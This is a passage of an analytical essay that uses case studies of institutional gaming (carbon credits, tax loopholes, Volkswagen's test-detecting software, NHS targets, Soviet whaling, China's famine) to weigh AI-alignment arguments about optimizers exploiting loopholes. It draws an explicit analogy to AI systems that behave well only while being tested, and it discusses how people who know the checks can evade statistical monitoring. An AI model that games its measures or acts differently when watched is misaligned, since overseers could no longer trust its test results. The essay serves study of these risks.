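The 19 projects in question received over 540 million credits, about a third of all that the CDM had issued, but the overall harm from the factories' behavior is disputed. Some factories received too many credits because they had raised production between 2001 and 2004, the period that set their baseline. Other projects received too few, and a study by the research institute Resources for the Future, described in the same Carbon Pulse article, found that the two errors may have cancelled out. Even if they did, that doesn't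 undermine Schneider's finding about how factories behaved, and no one could count on such errors to cancel out again.

A sister scheme, Joint Implementation, allowed similar projects in countries such as Russia. In *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, Schneider and Kollmuss (2015) studied Russian chemical plants that earned credits by destroying two powerful greenhouse gases, HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6). According to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*, they found that waste gas at two plants increased dramatically between 2008, when crediting began, and 2013.

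The Russian projects had started out with safeguards against this in their project documents. In 2011 three large projects took the safeguards out, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*, and then raised gas production to unprecedented levels. These firms did not need to find a clever route around the rule, because they could delete it. (Schneider declared a competing interest: he sat on the board of the CDM. But his own earlier study had been just as hard on that scheme.)

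This is the closest of the four cases to edge instantiation. The people who designed the credits wanted less greenhouse gas, and the highest-paying way to earn credits was to make more of it on purpose. But this strategy wasn't very hard to find, since any plant manager who knew the price of a credit could have worked it out.

The European Union, the main market for the credits, eventually stopped accepting those from HFC-23 projects, which once again ended the trouble by cutting off payment. This removed the reason to produce extra waste, but also the factories' financial reason to destroy the waste they produced anyway. Only a legal requirement could replace that incentive, and it would bring back the kind of problem described in the example of the two wastes.

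### After the double Irish

A government can end a subsidy more easily than it can stop companies from wanting to pay less tax. American multinationals used the "double Irish" to shelter the profits from their patents, software and brands. A company put the rights in a subsidiary registered in Ireland but managed from somewhere like Bermuda. Irish law treated the subsidiary as foreign because it was managed abroad, while American law treated it as Irish because it was registered in Ireland. A second Irish company then sold the products and paid most of the profit to the first as royalties. Fortune's *Ireland closes notorious double Irish tax loophole* (2014) explained that this arrangement could cut the tax on some of a company's income to close to zero.

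*The effect of closure of double Irish* (2023) estimates that the companies in its sample used the double Irish arrangement to move between $1.2 trillion and $1.4 trillion of profit to low-tax jurisdictions from 1998 to 2018.

In October 2014 Ireland's finance minister, Michael Noonan, announced that he was closing the loophole but giving existing users about five years to adjust. According to Christian Aid's *Impossible Structures*, tax advisers in the United States were pointing clients to alternatives before the end of that year, and Microsoft was among the companies that adopted them. One alternative, known as the "single malt", used a company managed from Malta instead of Bermuda. Christian Aid campaigns against tax avoidance, so it is not a neutral source, but Ireland and Malta later took the problem seriously enough to agree to close that route too.

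The single malt is a textbook example of a nearest unblocked strategy. It serves the same purpose as the arrangement it replaced and has nearly the same structure, but uses a different island.

Another substitute came from the Irish government. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The End of the Double Irish* (2024) describes how Ireland introduced incentives for multinationals to move their intellectual property into the country as it closed the old scheme, because it feared they would otherwise leave. One incentive was an allowance that let a company deduct the cost of intellectual property from the income it earned on that property. The deduction had been capped at 80% of that income each year. A record from the Oireachtas (2018), the Irish parliament, shows that the Finance Act of 2014 raised the cap to 100% from January 2015. The stated reasons were to match the treatment of similar assets elsewhere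 and to make Ireland attractive to companies that develop intellectual property.

Ireland's corporate tax rate was 12.5%. Under the old cap, a company with plenty of allowances still paid tax on a fifth of the income, an effective rate of 2.5%. Under the new cap, it could pay nothing until the allowances ran out. The change let companies use the same allowances sooner, without increasing the total benefit. But the timing would certainly have mattered to a company deciding in 2015 what to do with its Bermuda subsidiary.

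The programmers in Yudkowsky's argument want their patches to work, but the Irish government had conflicting aims, since it wanted to stop an embarrassing practice and keep the companies that used it. A firm that can move to another country has less need to outwit a government, because the government will look for a substitute for the blocked practice on the firm's behalf.

The closure still had some effect. According to *The effect of closure of double Irish*, after the full closure in 2020 companies redirected royalties to the United States worth 31% to 38% of the profit held in the arrangement in 2018. A few very large users account for much of the shift, and many others kept large amounts abroad. It is hard to know how much of the shift the closure caused, because the United States reformed its corporate tax in 2017 and began taxing part of companies' foreign income immediately, at a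 reduced rate.

Governments have since tried another kind of rule, a global minimum tax, which Ireland has adopted. It sets a minimum rate of 15% for large multinationals in each country. Nobody has to anticipate the next tax structure, because a government can charge the difference if the final rate is too low, whether the profit passes through Bermuda, Malta or an Irish allowance. In the earlier example, this would be like charging the firm for damage to the river, whichever waste had caused it.

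Firms can still resist such a rule by lobbying, which Kane counted as part of the antithesis. In 2025 the American government objected to the way the minimum tax applied to American companies, and the other G7 members agreed to exempt them from much of it. Ireland can still collect its own top-up on profits that American companies report there. Countries that can no longer compete on tax rates may compete with grants instead. The process hasn't ended more than a decade after Noonan's announcement, though each round seems to have made the cheapest kinds of avoidance harder.

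### Software that recognized the test

Volkswagen's response was much cruder. In about 2006, its engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market and realized that it could not meet new, stricter limits on nitrogen oxides, pollutants that damage the lungs, and still satisfy customers. Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a standard procedure. The engineers wrote software that detected this procedure and switched the engine to a cleaner mode. Prosecutors alleged that on the road the cars sometimes emitted 40 or more times the permitted amount, Automotive Fleet reported.

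Prosecutors also said that people at Volkswagen raised disagreements about the project at a meeting, and that a senior manager let it go ahead. Yudkowsky's argument that employees would object to monstrous plans depends on their having some power to stop one. Here the objections didn't stop the plan, even though it was illegal.

The company sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered that emissions on the road differed from those in the tests. Volkswagen at first denied using such software, then admitted it in September 2015. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that the company pleaded guilty in March 2017, agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties, and faced a total cost of about $21 billion, including vehicle repairs and buybacks. One of the charges was obstruction of justice, because employees had destroyed documents. The U.S.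 Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty* adds that the plea agreement put the company on probation for three years, with an independent monitor for at least that long.

Volkswagen could not argue, as McBarnet's creative compliers could, that it had kept to the letter of the law, because the law forbade exactly what it did. The company used a blocked strategy anyway because it didn't expect anyone to notice. A pure profit-maximizer would not distinguish sharply between creative compliance and a violation it expected to go unnoticed. It would treat a prohibition as a possible cost, multiplied by the chance of having to pay.

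Spread over the American cars, $21 billion comes to roughly $36,000 each. If managers had foreseen that bill but put the chance of exposure at 1%, the expected cost of cheating would have been about $360 a car, which is worth paying if an honest solution costs more. If they had put the chance at 50%, the expected cost would have been $18,000, more than almost any honest solution would cost. Nobody outside the company knows what odds its managers assumed, or whether they thought in those terms at all. But large penalties evidently deter people very little when they don't expect to be caught.

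More careful drafting would not have helped either, because the rule was clear and the fault lay in the measurement. Regulators used a laboratory result as a proxy for pollution on the road, and the software improved that result without reducing the pollution. The scheme collapsed when somebody measured a car's emissions on the road.

The Volkswagen case most closely resembles the fear that an AI system will behave well only while people are testing it. The resemblance is limited because Volkswagen's software had no aim of its own and did what engineers had programmed it to do. Still, the case shows that test results can look reassuring for years when the party being tested knows exactly what the test consists of.

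### How far the firms had to look

Each of these firms found a solution close to its existing practice. The mills burned the same fuel, the chemical plants ran the same process, the multinationals moved a subsidiary's management from one island to another, and Volkswagen changed some code. This fits the word "nearest" in "nearest unblocked strategy" very well. It gives less support to the extremity claim, because we would also expect a firm that satisfices to stop at the first cheap option.

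In the example of the two wastes, the firm had to discover and build a new chemical process. The cases also suggest that real firms turn first to changes on paper or in software, which cost little and take only weeks. Regulators who worry only about new technology may therefore miss these changes.

### Cars that just clear the line

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often firms do any of this, because even if 99% of firms followed every rule in good faith, the other 1% would still produce many scandals.

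At least 21 listed companies received the fuel credit, which looks more like a whole industry than a few rogue firms. Claiming it was legal and cost little, and companies would have struggled to justify passing it up to their shareholders. After the double Irish was closed, by contrast, a few outliers accounted for much of the money that moved. Many firms also avoid less tax than they legally could.

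Better evidence comes from studies that look at every firm under a rule, not just those accused of wrongdoing. Economists often use rules with a sharp cut-off, called a *notch*. The American Gas Guzzler Tax of 1978, for example, penalizes cars with low fuel economy, and the amount jumps at particular ratings. According to R&D World, moving from 22.4 to 22.5 miles per gallon can change a car's tax considerably, though the car burns almost the same amount of fuel.

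Notches let researchers detect responses that firms would otherwise keep to themselves, without observing their decisions or guessing at their motives. If carmakers ignored the tax, about as many models would fall just below a cut-off as just above it, because engineers have no other reason to prefer 22.5 to 22.4. If carmakers respond to the tax, there will be a gap just below the cut-off and a cluster just above it.

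Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found that carmakers adjusted their fuel economy ratings just enough to qualify for better treatment under both the Gas Guzzler Tax and the rules for the fuel economy labels that cars must carry. They did this for the labels even though the only gain was that the car looked more efficient to buyers.

Suppose a tax of $1,000 applies to any car rated below 22.5 miles per gallon, and each tenth of a mile per gallon of improvement costs the maker $40. The maker can avoid the tax by spending $40 on a car rated at 22.4, or $400 on one rated at 21.5. At 20.0, reaching the threshold costs as much as the tax, and below that it is cheaper to pay the tax. Improving a car already at 22.5 saves no tax. The policy was supposed to encourage efficiency in general, but it has the most effect on cars just below the threshold.

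This is good evidence that the loophole claim holds for ordinary firms. The carmakers in the study had broken no law, and they were responding to a minor rule with modest sums at stake. The study also suggests that firms can optimize very finely when the reward is clear and they know how to get it. They might miss larger profits elsewhere because those are harder to see.

But it is also evidence against a simple version of the extremity claim. In the invented example, the best response for the car at 22.4 is to improve it by a tenth of a mile per gallon and stop. A perfect maximizer would do the same, so a modest response does not show that a firm is optimizing weakly. How extreme an optimizer's behaviour looks depends partly on how the rule is structured, and a rule with a cut-off rewards firms for getting just past it.

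Carmakers may be unusual because they employ thousands of engineers, must test their products anyway, and know the exact number they have to reach. A restaurant with a vague duty to keep its kitchen clean has no such number, and its owner may lack the time or skill to find the least an inspector would accept. That difficulty is one reason some lawyers prefer broad standards to precise limits, but studies of notches can't show how firms behave under such standards.

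## What public bodies do when they are given numerical targets

Most schools, hospitals and ministries don't exist to make a profit, so studying them can help show whether loophole-seeking is peculiar to business. In 1940 the sociologist Robert Merton gave a reason to think it isn't. He described officials whose training and careers reward them for following rules, and who gradually come to treat the rules as ends in themselves, which he called the displacement of goals. Such an official may turn someone away over an incomplete form, even though that person plainly qualifies for help.

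Merton's official is trying to stay out of trouble and has no score to raise, so he isn't much of an optimizer. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, came closer to the loophole claim in the 1970s with what is now called Campbell's law: the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will distort the activity it tracks.

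The law predicts corruption but not how much. Someone who has to raise a number can work harder, neglect whatever the number doesn't measure, or lie. The extremity claim implies that people will go as far as they can with whichever of these benefits them most.

### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

By the early 2000s, many American teachers had strong incentives to raise their pupils' test scores. *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, notes that teachers in California schools with large gains could qualify for merit pay of up to $25,000. Some other states made all staff at persistently failing schools reapply for their jobs. Supporters of such schemes expected teachers to work harder, and opponents expected them to neglect subjects that were not on the test. The economist Steven Levitt said in Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve*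 that neither side had worried about outright cheating.

Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for cheating in Chicago's public schools, using test results from third to seventh grade. A teacher who collects the answer sheets can change wrong answers or fill in questions a pupil never reached. Jacob and Levitt reasoned that this would leave two traces, and they built an algorithm to find classes with both.

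One sign that someone has tampered with a test is an unlikely run of correct answers. Suppose each pupil in a weak class has a 30% chance of getting any particular hard question right. If the questions are independent, a given pupil has about a 1 in 1,400 chance (0.3⁶) of getting six in a row right. If ten pupils out of 25 do so, and several of them missed easier questions earlier in the test, somebody may well have filled in the answers for them, though the teacher may instead have just taught that topic very well.

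The other trace, a suspiciously large gain followed by a suspiciously small one, helps to rule out honest teaching as the cause. Pupils usually still know most of what they learned a year later, but those whose teacher altered their answers start the next year knowing less than their scores imply. Neither trace proves much alone, but honest teaching rarely produces both.

Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4–5% of elementary school classrooms each year. Cheating responded strongly to fairly minor changes in incentives, as Campbell's law would predict. NCTQ's *Please Put Down Your Pencils. I'll Take It From Here* (2003) adds that cheating was more likely in the lowest-performing classrooms. Chicago officials later retested some classes under close supervision. Classes the algorithm had flagged lost much of their gains, while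 classes with large gains but normal-looking answers mostly kept theirs.

The true share of cheats must be higher than the estimate, since a teacher who changed a few scattered answers or gave pupils extra time would be hard to detect. Even so, most teachers probably didn't alter answer sheets, although it was easy and few people were checking. This is some evidence against the extremity claim, because a teacher whose only aim was a high score would have cheated whenever the risk was small enough. People have other aims at work, and the school board can't replace those aims with a test score.

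The optimizers here were individuals, and the test score did not measure whether the pupils had learned anything. This kind of cheating was also fairly easy to stop, because the school system could send someone else to supervise the test.

### Stars for English hospitals

From 2001, the government rated England's National Health Service trusts, the organizations that run hospitals and ambulance services, from zero to three stars and published the ratings. About 50 kinds of target counted toward each rating, but a few key targets counted most. Managers of trusts that did badly faced public shaming and a greater risk of being fired.

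Reported performance improved sharply. Since 1996, ambulance services had been expected to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. After the target became a key part of the star rating in 2002–03, even the worst service reached nearly 70% within the year. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004.

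Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, examined how much of the reported improvement was real. Evidence from inspectors, auditors, surveys of doctors and a parliamentary committee showed that NHS trusts had found several ways to meet a target without doing much for patients.

| Target | How some trusts met it |
|---|---|
| Reach urgent calls within 8 minutes | Recorded slightly late arrivals as on time |
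| Keep emergency visits under 4 hours | Left patients in ambulances outside until staff were ready |
| Move emergency admissions from a trolley to a bed within 12 hours | Put the trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds |
| See new eye patients sooner | Cancelled or delayed follow-up appointments |

Some ambulance services reported a spike in the number of calls reached in eight minutes, the target time, much as car models clustered just past each fuel economy tax threshold. If a service records its response times honestly, the number of calls should tail off fairly smoothly on either side of eight minutes. Inspectors found signs that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their times. Services also varied suspiciously in what they counted as urgent, with some putting fewer than 10% of emergency calls in the top category and others more than 50%.

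In 2004–05, official figures showed that emergency departments saw 96% of patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said that this had happened to them. Some of that gap may be due to poor memory. The evidence from the eye clinic is harder to dismiss. Follow-up appointments did not count towards its waiting-time target, and at one large hospital 25 patients lost their vision over two years because of cancellations and delays. The true number is probably higher. This is a fairly exact case of Russell's neglected variable, since the clinic shifted time from follow-up patients, whom the target left out, to the patients it covered.

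The trusts gamed their targets, but many patients also got treated sooner. At the end of March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than a year for a planned admission, compared with 10% of those waiting in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings. The economist Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland in more detail and concluded that the English regime cut waits. False records are unlikely to account for most of the difference. Auditors who spot-checked 41 trusts in 2002 found errors at 19 but deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at only three.

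In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organizations had gamed a target. Nobody audited the data systematically, so the real share could be higher. Some trusts were open about poor performance. St George's in London twice reported bad runs of results in its heart and lung transplant programme, and suspended the programme before the government could withdraw its status. Bevan and Hood worry that such candour doesn't last, because honest managers see dishonest ones get good star ratings and learn to copy them.

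This is a better test of the loophole claim than Chicago, because many of the tricks broke no rule. It also gives some support to a mild version of the extremity claim, in which managers use the easiest tricks first and stop once they meet the target. Ambulance services seem to have aimed for 75% and gone little further. Some allegedly met the target by moving depots from the countryside into towns, which left rural patients waiting longer.

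Outsiders exposed much of the gaming. The government had little reason to look for it, since every improved figure made ministers look good too. It dropped the star ratings after 2005, but Bevan and Hood thought the new system, which kept the targets and relied more on self-assessment, would make gaming harder to detect. They recommended proper audits, in-person visits, and some randomness in what inspectors measure and when.

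There is good reason not to rely on statistics alone to detect misconduct, because people who know what is being checked can avoid detection. Harold Shipman, a family doctor, murdered at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. A later analysis of death records suggested that routine monitoring would have flagged him in 1988. But he seems to have been able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion, so he would probably have stayed below the threshold if he had known it. Jacob and Levitt's algorithm for detecting cheating by teachers has the same weakness. It worked on answer sheets from teachers who didn't know anyone would look for blocks of identical answers, and a teacher who did know could scatter the altered answers.

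### Whales by the ton

In the Soviet whaling industry, the inspectors were on the same bonus scheme as the whalers. The Soviet Union signed the 1946 convention that regulates whaling but secretly broke its rules for about three decades from 1948. Using formerly secret reports and interviews with people who had worked on the ships, *Too Much Is Never Enough* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2014) estimates that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and did not report 178,726 of them. In the Antarctic, the fleets killed 48,721 humpbacks but reported only 2,710.

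Soviet state planners set each whaling fleet a production target. *Soviet Illegal Whaling*, by Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, reports that workers earned a bonus of 25% of their salary for meeting the target and 60% for exceeding it by 20%. Captains who fell short risked demotion. Planners often based the next year's target on the last year's catch, so a good season made the next target harder to meet. In 1961–62 the fleet of the factory ship *Sovetskaya Rossiya* had a target of 128,500 tons and produced about 141,900. Its next target was 138,150 tons, and it produced about 154,000.

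Economists call this a ratchet, and it gives people a reason to hold back. Bevan and Hood quote a saying about Soviet managers that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". In the whaling reports they examined, Ivashchenko and colleagues found only one fleet that had beaten its yearly target by 20%. But the whalers also had little reason to slow down. Planners paid bonuses by the month, so a good month did not make up for a bad one, and fleets and work shifts competed for prizes.

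The most wasteful feature of the plan was that it counted the gross weight of the whales, although crews threw away much or most of each animal. The ministry used this measure because it reviewed whaling together with fishing, where the catch weighs about as much as the product. Crews could not weigh a whale at sea, so they measured its length and looked up the weight in a table. A rotten carcass counted as much as a fresh one, and crews sometimes hauled a whale on deck, measured it and pushed it straight back into the sea.

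The plan included separate targets for particular products, but gross weight came first. In 1964 the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet reached 116% of its target for raw weight but only 81% of its target for edible blubber. This part of the story is a clear case of loophole-seeking, because the state presumably wanted oil and meat but rewarded, and received, gross weight.

Soviet whaling had some economic purpose, although people sometimes describe it as having none. The Soviet Union badly needed fats after the Second World War, and internal reports suggest that the big new fleets made money in the early years, at least by Soviet accounting. But demand for many of the products was weak, and the industry did not have to make a profit to survive. A well-known calculation that the fleets' whale oil cost 2.4 times as much to produce as to buy relied on the false catch figures.

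Unlike the waste, the illegal killing was not permitted by any gap in the convention, and everyone from the harpooners to the ministry knew that. Inspectors reported in 1966 that 73% of the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet's catch broke the rules, and that the fleet still missed its target. One team of inspectors described its main task as both helping to fulfil the plan and reducing violations. In 1968 inspectors received two telegrams at the same time. In one, a deputy minister called the killing of undersized whales unacceptable. The other suggested adding 12,000 tons to the plan. The captains grew careful and caught nothing for three days, but the killing resumed after instructions arrived to fulfil the plan unconditionally.

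Those three days show that the crews could obey the rules, and did so as soon as they believed that their superiors meant it. The optimizer was therefore the chain of command, acting through the whalers, and a stricter inspector on the ship could have done little about it.

The lies also misled the people trying to protect the whales. Soviet fleets killed large numbers of small female sperm whales in the North Pacific and reported them as large males. The International Whaling Commission concluded that whalers were taking too many males and lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres, hoping to shift the hunt towards females, which were in fact already more depleted than males.

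Norway proposed outside observers in 1954 to prevent cheating. The Soviet delegation, often with Japanese help, found procedural reasons to delay them until 1972. Large-scale illegal whaling then ended, but some cheating continued. Soviet ships carried Japanese observers while Japan was buying Soviet whale meat. Some of the observers knew about illegal catches, and others missed them. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* describes how catchers radioed ahead so that the factory ship's crew could distract the observer for the half hour it took to cut up a whale. In the scheme's first year, the fleets illegally killed at least 17 blue whales, far fewer than before, though by then there were also far fewer whales to catch.

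### Grain quotas in the Great Leap Forward

China's famine of 1959–61 was a far greater disaster than any of these. Estimates of the death toll range from 16.5 million to 45 million, and a well-known one is 30 million. The famine happened during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialize quickly and collectivize farming. The state took grain from the countryside to feed the cities, pay for imported equipment and build up reserves.

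Local officials boasted of enormous harvests, and the government believed them and took too much grain, but this familiar explanation does not fully account for the famine. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, calculated that after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside still had about 2,330 calories per person per day, when roughly 800 were needed to prevent mass death. Rural China as a whole had enough food, so some places must have had far too little. Yet death rates were higher in the provinces that grew more grain per person.

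In their explanation, the government fixed each region's delivery quota in advance, based on past harvests. Because information travelled slowly, those harvests were often two or more years old. The government took a larger share from the more productive regions, and it still collected the quota when the harvest fell.

Meng and colleagues illustrate the effect with two farming regions and a city that have equal populations. Each needs 100 tons of grain. One harvest in five is bad, and a bad harvest is 20% smaller than a normal one. The government works out the average harvest and sets quotas that would give each place about 134 tons on average.

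| | Normal harvest | Bad harvest | Quota | Left after a normal harvest | Left after a bad harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 250 | 200 | 106 | 144 | 94 |
| Region B | 170 | 136 | 29 | 141 | 107 |
| City | 0 | 0 | – | 134 | 134 |

In the bad year, region A grows the most grain but is the only place where people go hungry. The total harvest is 336 tons, or 112 for each place, so everyone could have eaten. Region A loses more grain than region B in the 20% drop because its harvest was larger to begin with, and because the quota is fixed, its people bear the whole loss.

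To measure the quota system's effect, Meng and colleagues estimated each province's expected harvest from its past harvests, and its actual harvest from its weather, land and population. Death rates rose with the gap between the two. The quota system accounted for 32–43% of the famine's excess deaths, depending on the statistical controls. Other causes, including how fanatically local leaders carried out the campaign, accounted for more than half.

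The rigidity was partly a defence against gaming. Local officials had long underreported harvests to keep more grain at home and overreported them to please their superiors. A fixed quota removes much of the reason to lie about this year's harvest, because deliveries don't depend on this year's report. It also removes a starving county's only quick way to ask for relief. Inflated reports could still do harm, because they raised later quotas unless auditors caught them.

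Politics blocked the remaining channels for bad news. A purge in 1957 had sent many capable officials, including statisticians, for re-education. Mao and his allies refused to believe reports of poor harvests. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned of famine in July 1959, months before the state collected that year's grain, but the leadership ignored him. Some officials blamed any shortages on villages not enforcing collective farming strictly enough. The state had banned private stores of grain and stopped peasants from leaving, so families in hungry villages could neither fall back on reserves nor go where there was food.

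The government began to respond in the summer of 1960, after a large share of the victims had died. It sent recently recruited factory workers back to their villages and let families store and cook their own food again. In 1961 it ended the famine by shipping large amounts of grain to the countryside, using up 30 million tons of reserves. It also began to import more grain than it exported. By 1965 it was taking about 10% of the harvest, down from a peak of almost 30%. The quota system otherwise stayed much the same.

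### Which of these harms came from searching

Edge instantiation is a claim about search, so a bad outcome under a numerical target isn't necessarily an example of it. People can also do terrible things because they obey a bad order or are too frightened to report that it is failing.

In the cases of the eye clinic, the spike in ambulance times and the rotten whales, somebody noticed a difference between what the government measured and what it wanted, and exploited it. It is less clear how many whales died because the plan counted weight. If the plan had counted barrels of oil, crews would have had no reason to tow in useless carcasses, but with targets this high they would still have killed protected whales to fill the barrels.

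Very little of the famine fits Yudkowsky's argument. Officials who exaggerated their harvests to win promotion were certainly gaming a measure. But the mechanism that Meng and colleagues identified is almost the opposite of a search, because the government chose a quantity in advance and then failed to reconsider it. Ideology, fear and missing information explain most of the rest. A company or an AI system could also have all of these problems, but they would be a separate danger from the one Yudkowsky describes.

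There is a simple check on this. If a harm comes from successful optimization, a more capable optimizer with the same objective should do more of it. A cleverer eye clinic would have found more appointments to cancel. A cleverer Chinese government, even one that cared only about grain and steel, would have taken less grain in 1959, because starving people make poor farm workers. The harvest fell again in 1960, partly because labourers were too weak to work and hungry villagers had eaten the seed. A planner who wanted as many tons of whale as possible over 30 years would likewise have left more whales alive to breed, as Soviet scientists kept recommending in reports that the state stamped secret. (An official who expected to be in the job for only two years might have done exactly what these officials did.)

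On this test, the smaller harms are better evidence for edge instantiation than the famine, which was the largest. The famine lends weight to the suggestion that governments are a better comparison than companies for destructive power. It also shows that an institution can kill tens of millions of people without finding an ingenious solution, provided that it controls the food and nobody can make it respond to objections.

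## How far firms fall short of maximizing profit

The extremity claim is hard to test on firms because an outsider has to work out which action would have been most profitable. Researchers have done this in a few markets, and most of the firms they studied made less profit than they could have, some far less.

Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, expected firms to fall short of maximizing profit. In the 1950s he introduced economists to the idea of satisficing, which means settling for the first option that is good enough. A satisficer's standard for "good enough" rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they aren't. A manufacturer that wants a 10% margin and tries a price that yields 11% will keep that price, even if another would have yielded 14%. Simon thought managers had to work like this because they have to find their options themselves, which is most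 of the work of making a decision.

A satisficer differs from a maximizer who counts the cost of searching. The factory owner who won't pay more than 200 to find a cheaper way round a ban can set that limit because the owner knows what a substitute would save. A firm that has never looked for a better price doesn't know what it is missing, so it can't calculate how long to look. If searching gets cheaper, a maximizer starts looking again, but a satisficer that already meets its target may not.

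Richard Cyert and James March, in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), questioned whether a firm has a single objective. They described it as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and others who bargain over several goals. The production department likes long, steady runs, while the sales department wants variety and plenty of stock. Firms avoid much of the conflict by attending to different goals at different times. They look for new options mainly when they miss a target, and they start with options close to what they already do, which fits the paper mills and chemical plants that found loopholes close to their existing operations. In good years the coalition absorbs the surplus as *organizational slack*, such as extra staff or generous pay. In bad years the firm cuts this slack, making savings it could have made earlier.

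### Why a firm might pass up profit

If firms fall short of maximum profit because their search for profitable options is limited, the gap should shrink as they become more skilled. If they know of more profitable options but fear the consequences of taking them, the gap should shrink when penalties weaken. If managers have aims of their own, such as a quiet life or a larger department, the gap should vary with the managers' incentives.

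Greater intelligence would directly remove only the limits on a firm's ability to search for more profitable options. A more intelligent firm would still risk punishment for breaking the law, though it may be better at avoiding detection, and its managers may still prefer an easier life to higher profits.

A firm may also appear to fall short of maximizing profit only because the researcher left out a cost. This is a serious problem for studies of shop prices and taxes, but less so for the studies of electricity.

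### The same price in every store

In *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow (2019) found that many American chains charge nearly the same price for a product in all their stores. In theory, a supermarket chain should charge more in stores where customers care less about price, which often means richer areas. They estimated that uniform pricing costs a typical chain millions of dollars a year.

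An invented example shows how such a habit can survive. Suppose an item costs the chain $2. At a price of *p* dollars, a store in a poorer town sells 100 − 10*p* of them a week and a store in a richer town sells 120 − 10*p*. The best prices are $6 and $7, which bring in $160 and $250, or $410 altogether. A single price of $6.50 brings in $405. Both prices are wrong by 50 cents, but the chain loses little more than 1% of its profit, because profit is nearly flat around its peak. (Twice the error would cost four times as much.)

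The effect on customers is larger. Shoppers in the poorer town pay 50 cents more than they would if the chain maximized its profit. Uniform pricing had a similar effect during the Great Recession, when it limited how far store prices fell in the American counties where house prices had dropped most.

Limited search probably explains part of chains' uniform pricing. Retail managers often say that local pricing is hard to do, and it is difficult to estimate from one store's sales how its customers respond to a price. Chains may also fear that customers will resent paying more than people in the next town, which is a kind of deterrence. For some chains, one price may be the best policy. If a chain commits to a national price, its rivals have less reason to compete with it town by town, so a chain with competitors almost everywhere can earn more.

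A field experiment avoids some of this doubt, because it can show whether the extra profit was available. *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* (Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues, 2019) cites one by Cho and Rust, who found that car rental companies could raise their profits with two changes that were easy to think of, charging less for cars with higher mileage and keeping their cars longer.

Firms also neglect fairly ordinary ways of running themselves better. In *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices across Firms and Countries* (2007), Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen scored manufacturers in America and Europe on practices such as tracking output and rewarding good work. Scores varied widely, and firms with higher scores tended to be more productive. Poor management was more common where competition was weak, which fits Stross's claim that competition pushes firms to make money.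 These are only correlations, however, and a practice that is profitable in one factory may not be in another.

### Why companies pay any tax at all

The multinationals that used the double Irish worked hard to avoid tax, but they may be unusual. According to Chicago Booth's *Businesses, Want to Pay Less Tax?*, David Weisbach of the University of Chicago said that, with so many tax shelters available, it was not clear "why any business pays tax at all". Researchers call the question of why firms don't use more shelters the *undersheltering puzzle*.

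Companies vary widely in how much tax they pay. At least 88 American corporations paid no income tax in 2025, according to *What Makes Companies Dodge Taxes?* from the McCombs School of Business. Dyreng, Hanlon and Maydew found in 2008 that others pay the full statutory rate or more. *The Asymmetric Tax Consequences of Foreign Tax Haven Use* calls it a puzzle that some firms don't do more tax planning, since the documented risks are fairly low.

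Charles McClure, an accounting researcher, thinks tax avoidance costs companies more than it seems to. He studied the effects of FIN 48, an interpretation of American accounting rules that took effect in late 2006. It requires a company to record a tax saving as a liability if the authorities would be likely enough to overturn it, so the saving doesn't immediately raise reported profit. In McClure's model of 2,583 companies, this increased tax payments by 2.8% between 2007 and 2016, or about $27 million for the average company. He also estimated that the side effects of avoidance, such as dealing with damage to reputation, reduced earnings before tax by an average of 7.4%. If that is right, many companies that seem to overpay tax avoid shelters because they are expensive.

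The response to FIN 48 also suggests that managers care about reported profit as well as cash. The rule didn't change what companies owed, only how soon a tax saving showed up in their reported profit. That gave managers who want to report high profits an obvious reason to respond. A company that cared only about cash would have had little reason to, except that disclosure might draw an auditor's attention.

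Reputation is another common explanation for why firms don't avoid more tax, as *The Reputational Costs of Tax Avoidance* (2014) notes. In a survey that Graham and colleagues published the same year, tax executives said it was an important reason for turning schemes down. Surveys like this probably understate how often firms miss schemes because they haven't looked hard enough, since executives can only give reasons for rejecting schemes they knew about.

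Skill seems to matter too. *The Role of Managerial Ability in Corporate Tax Avoidance* found that companies whose executives were at the upper quartile for using resources efficiently had a one-year cash tax rate 3.15% lower than those at the lower quartile. The more able managers claimed more research credits and shifted more income to tax havens. This is what we would expect if search is limited, but the effect is modest, and there is some evidence that more able managers use fewer of the most aggressive schemes, especially at firms with more reputation to protect. They may be better at both finding savings and seeing which ones will cause trouble.

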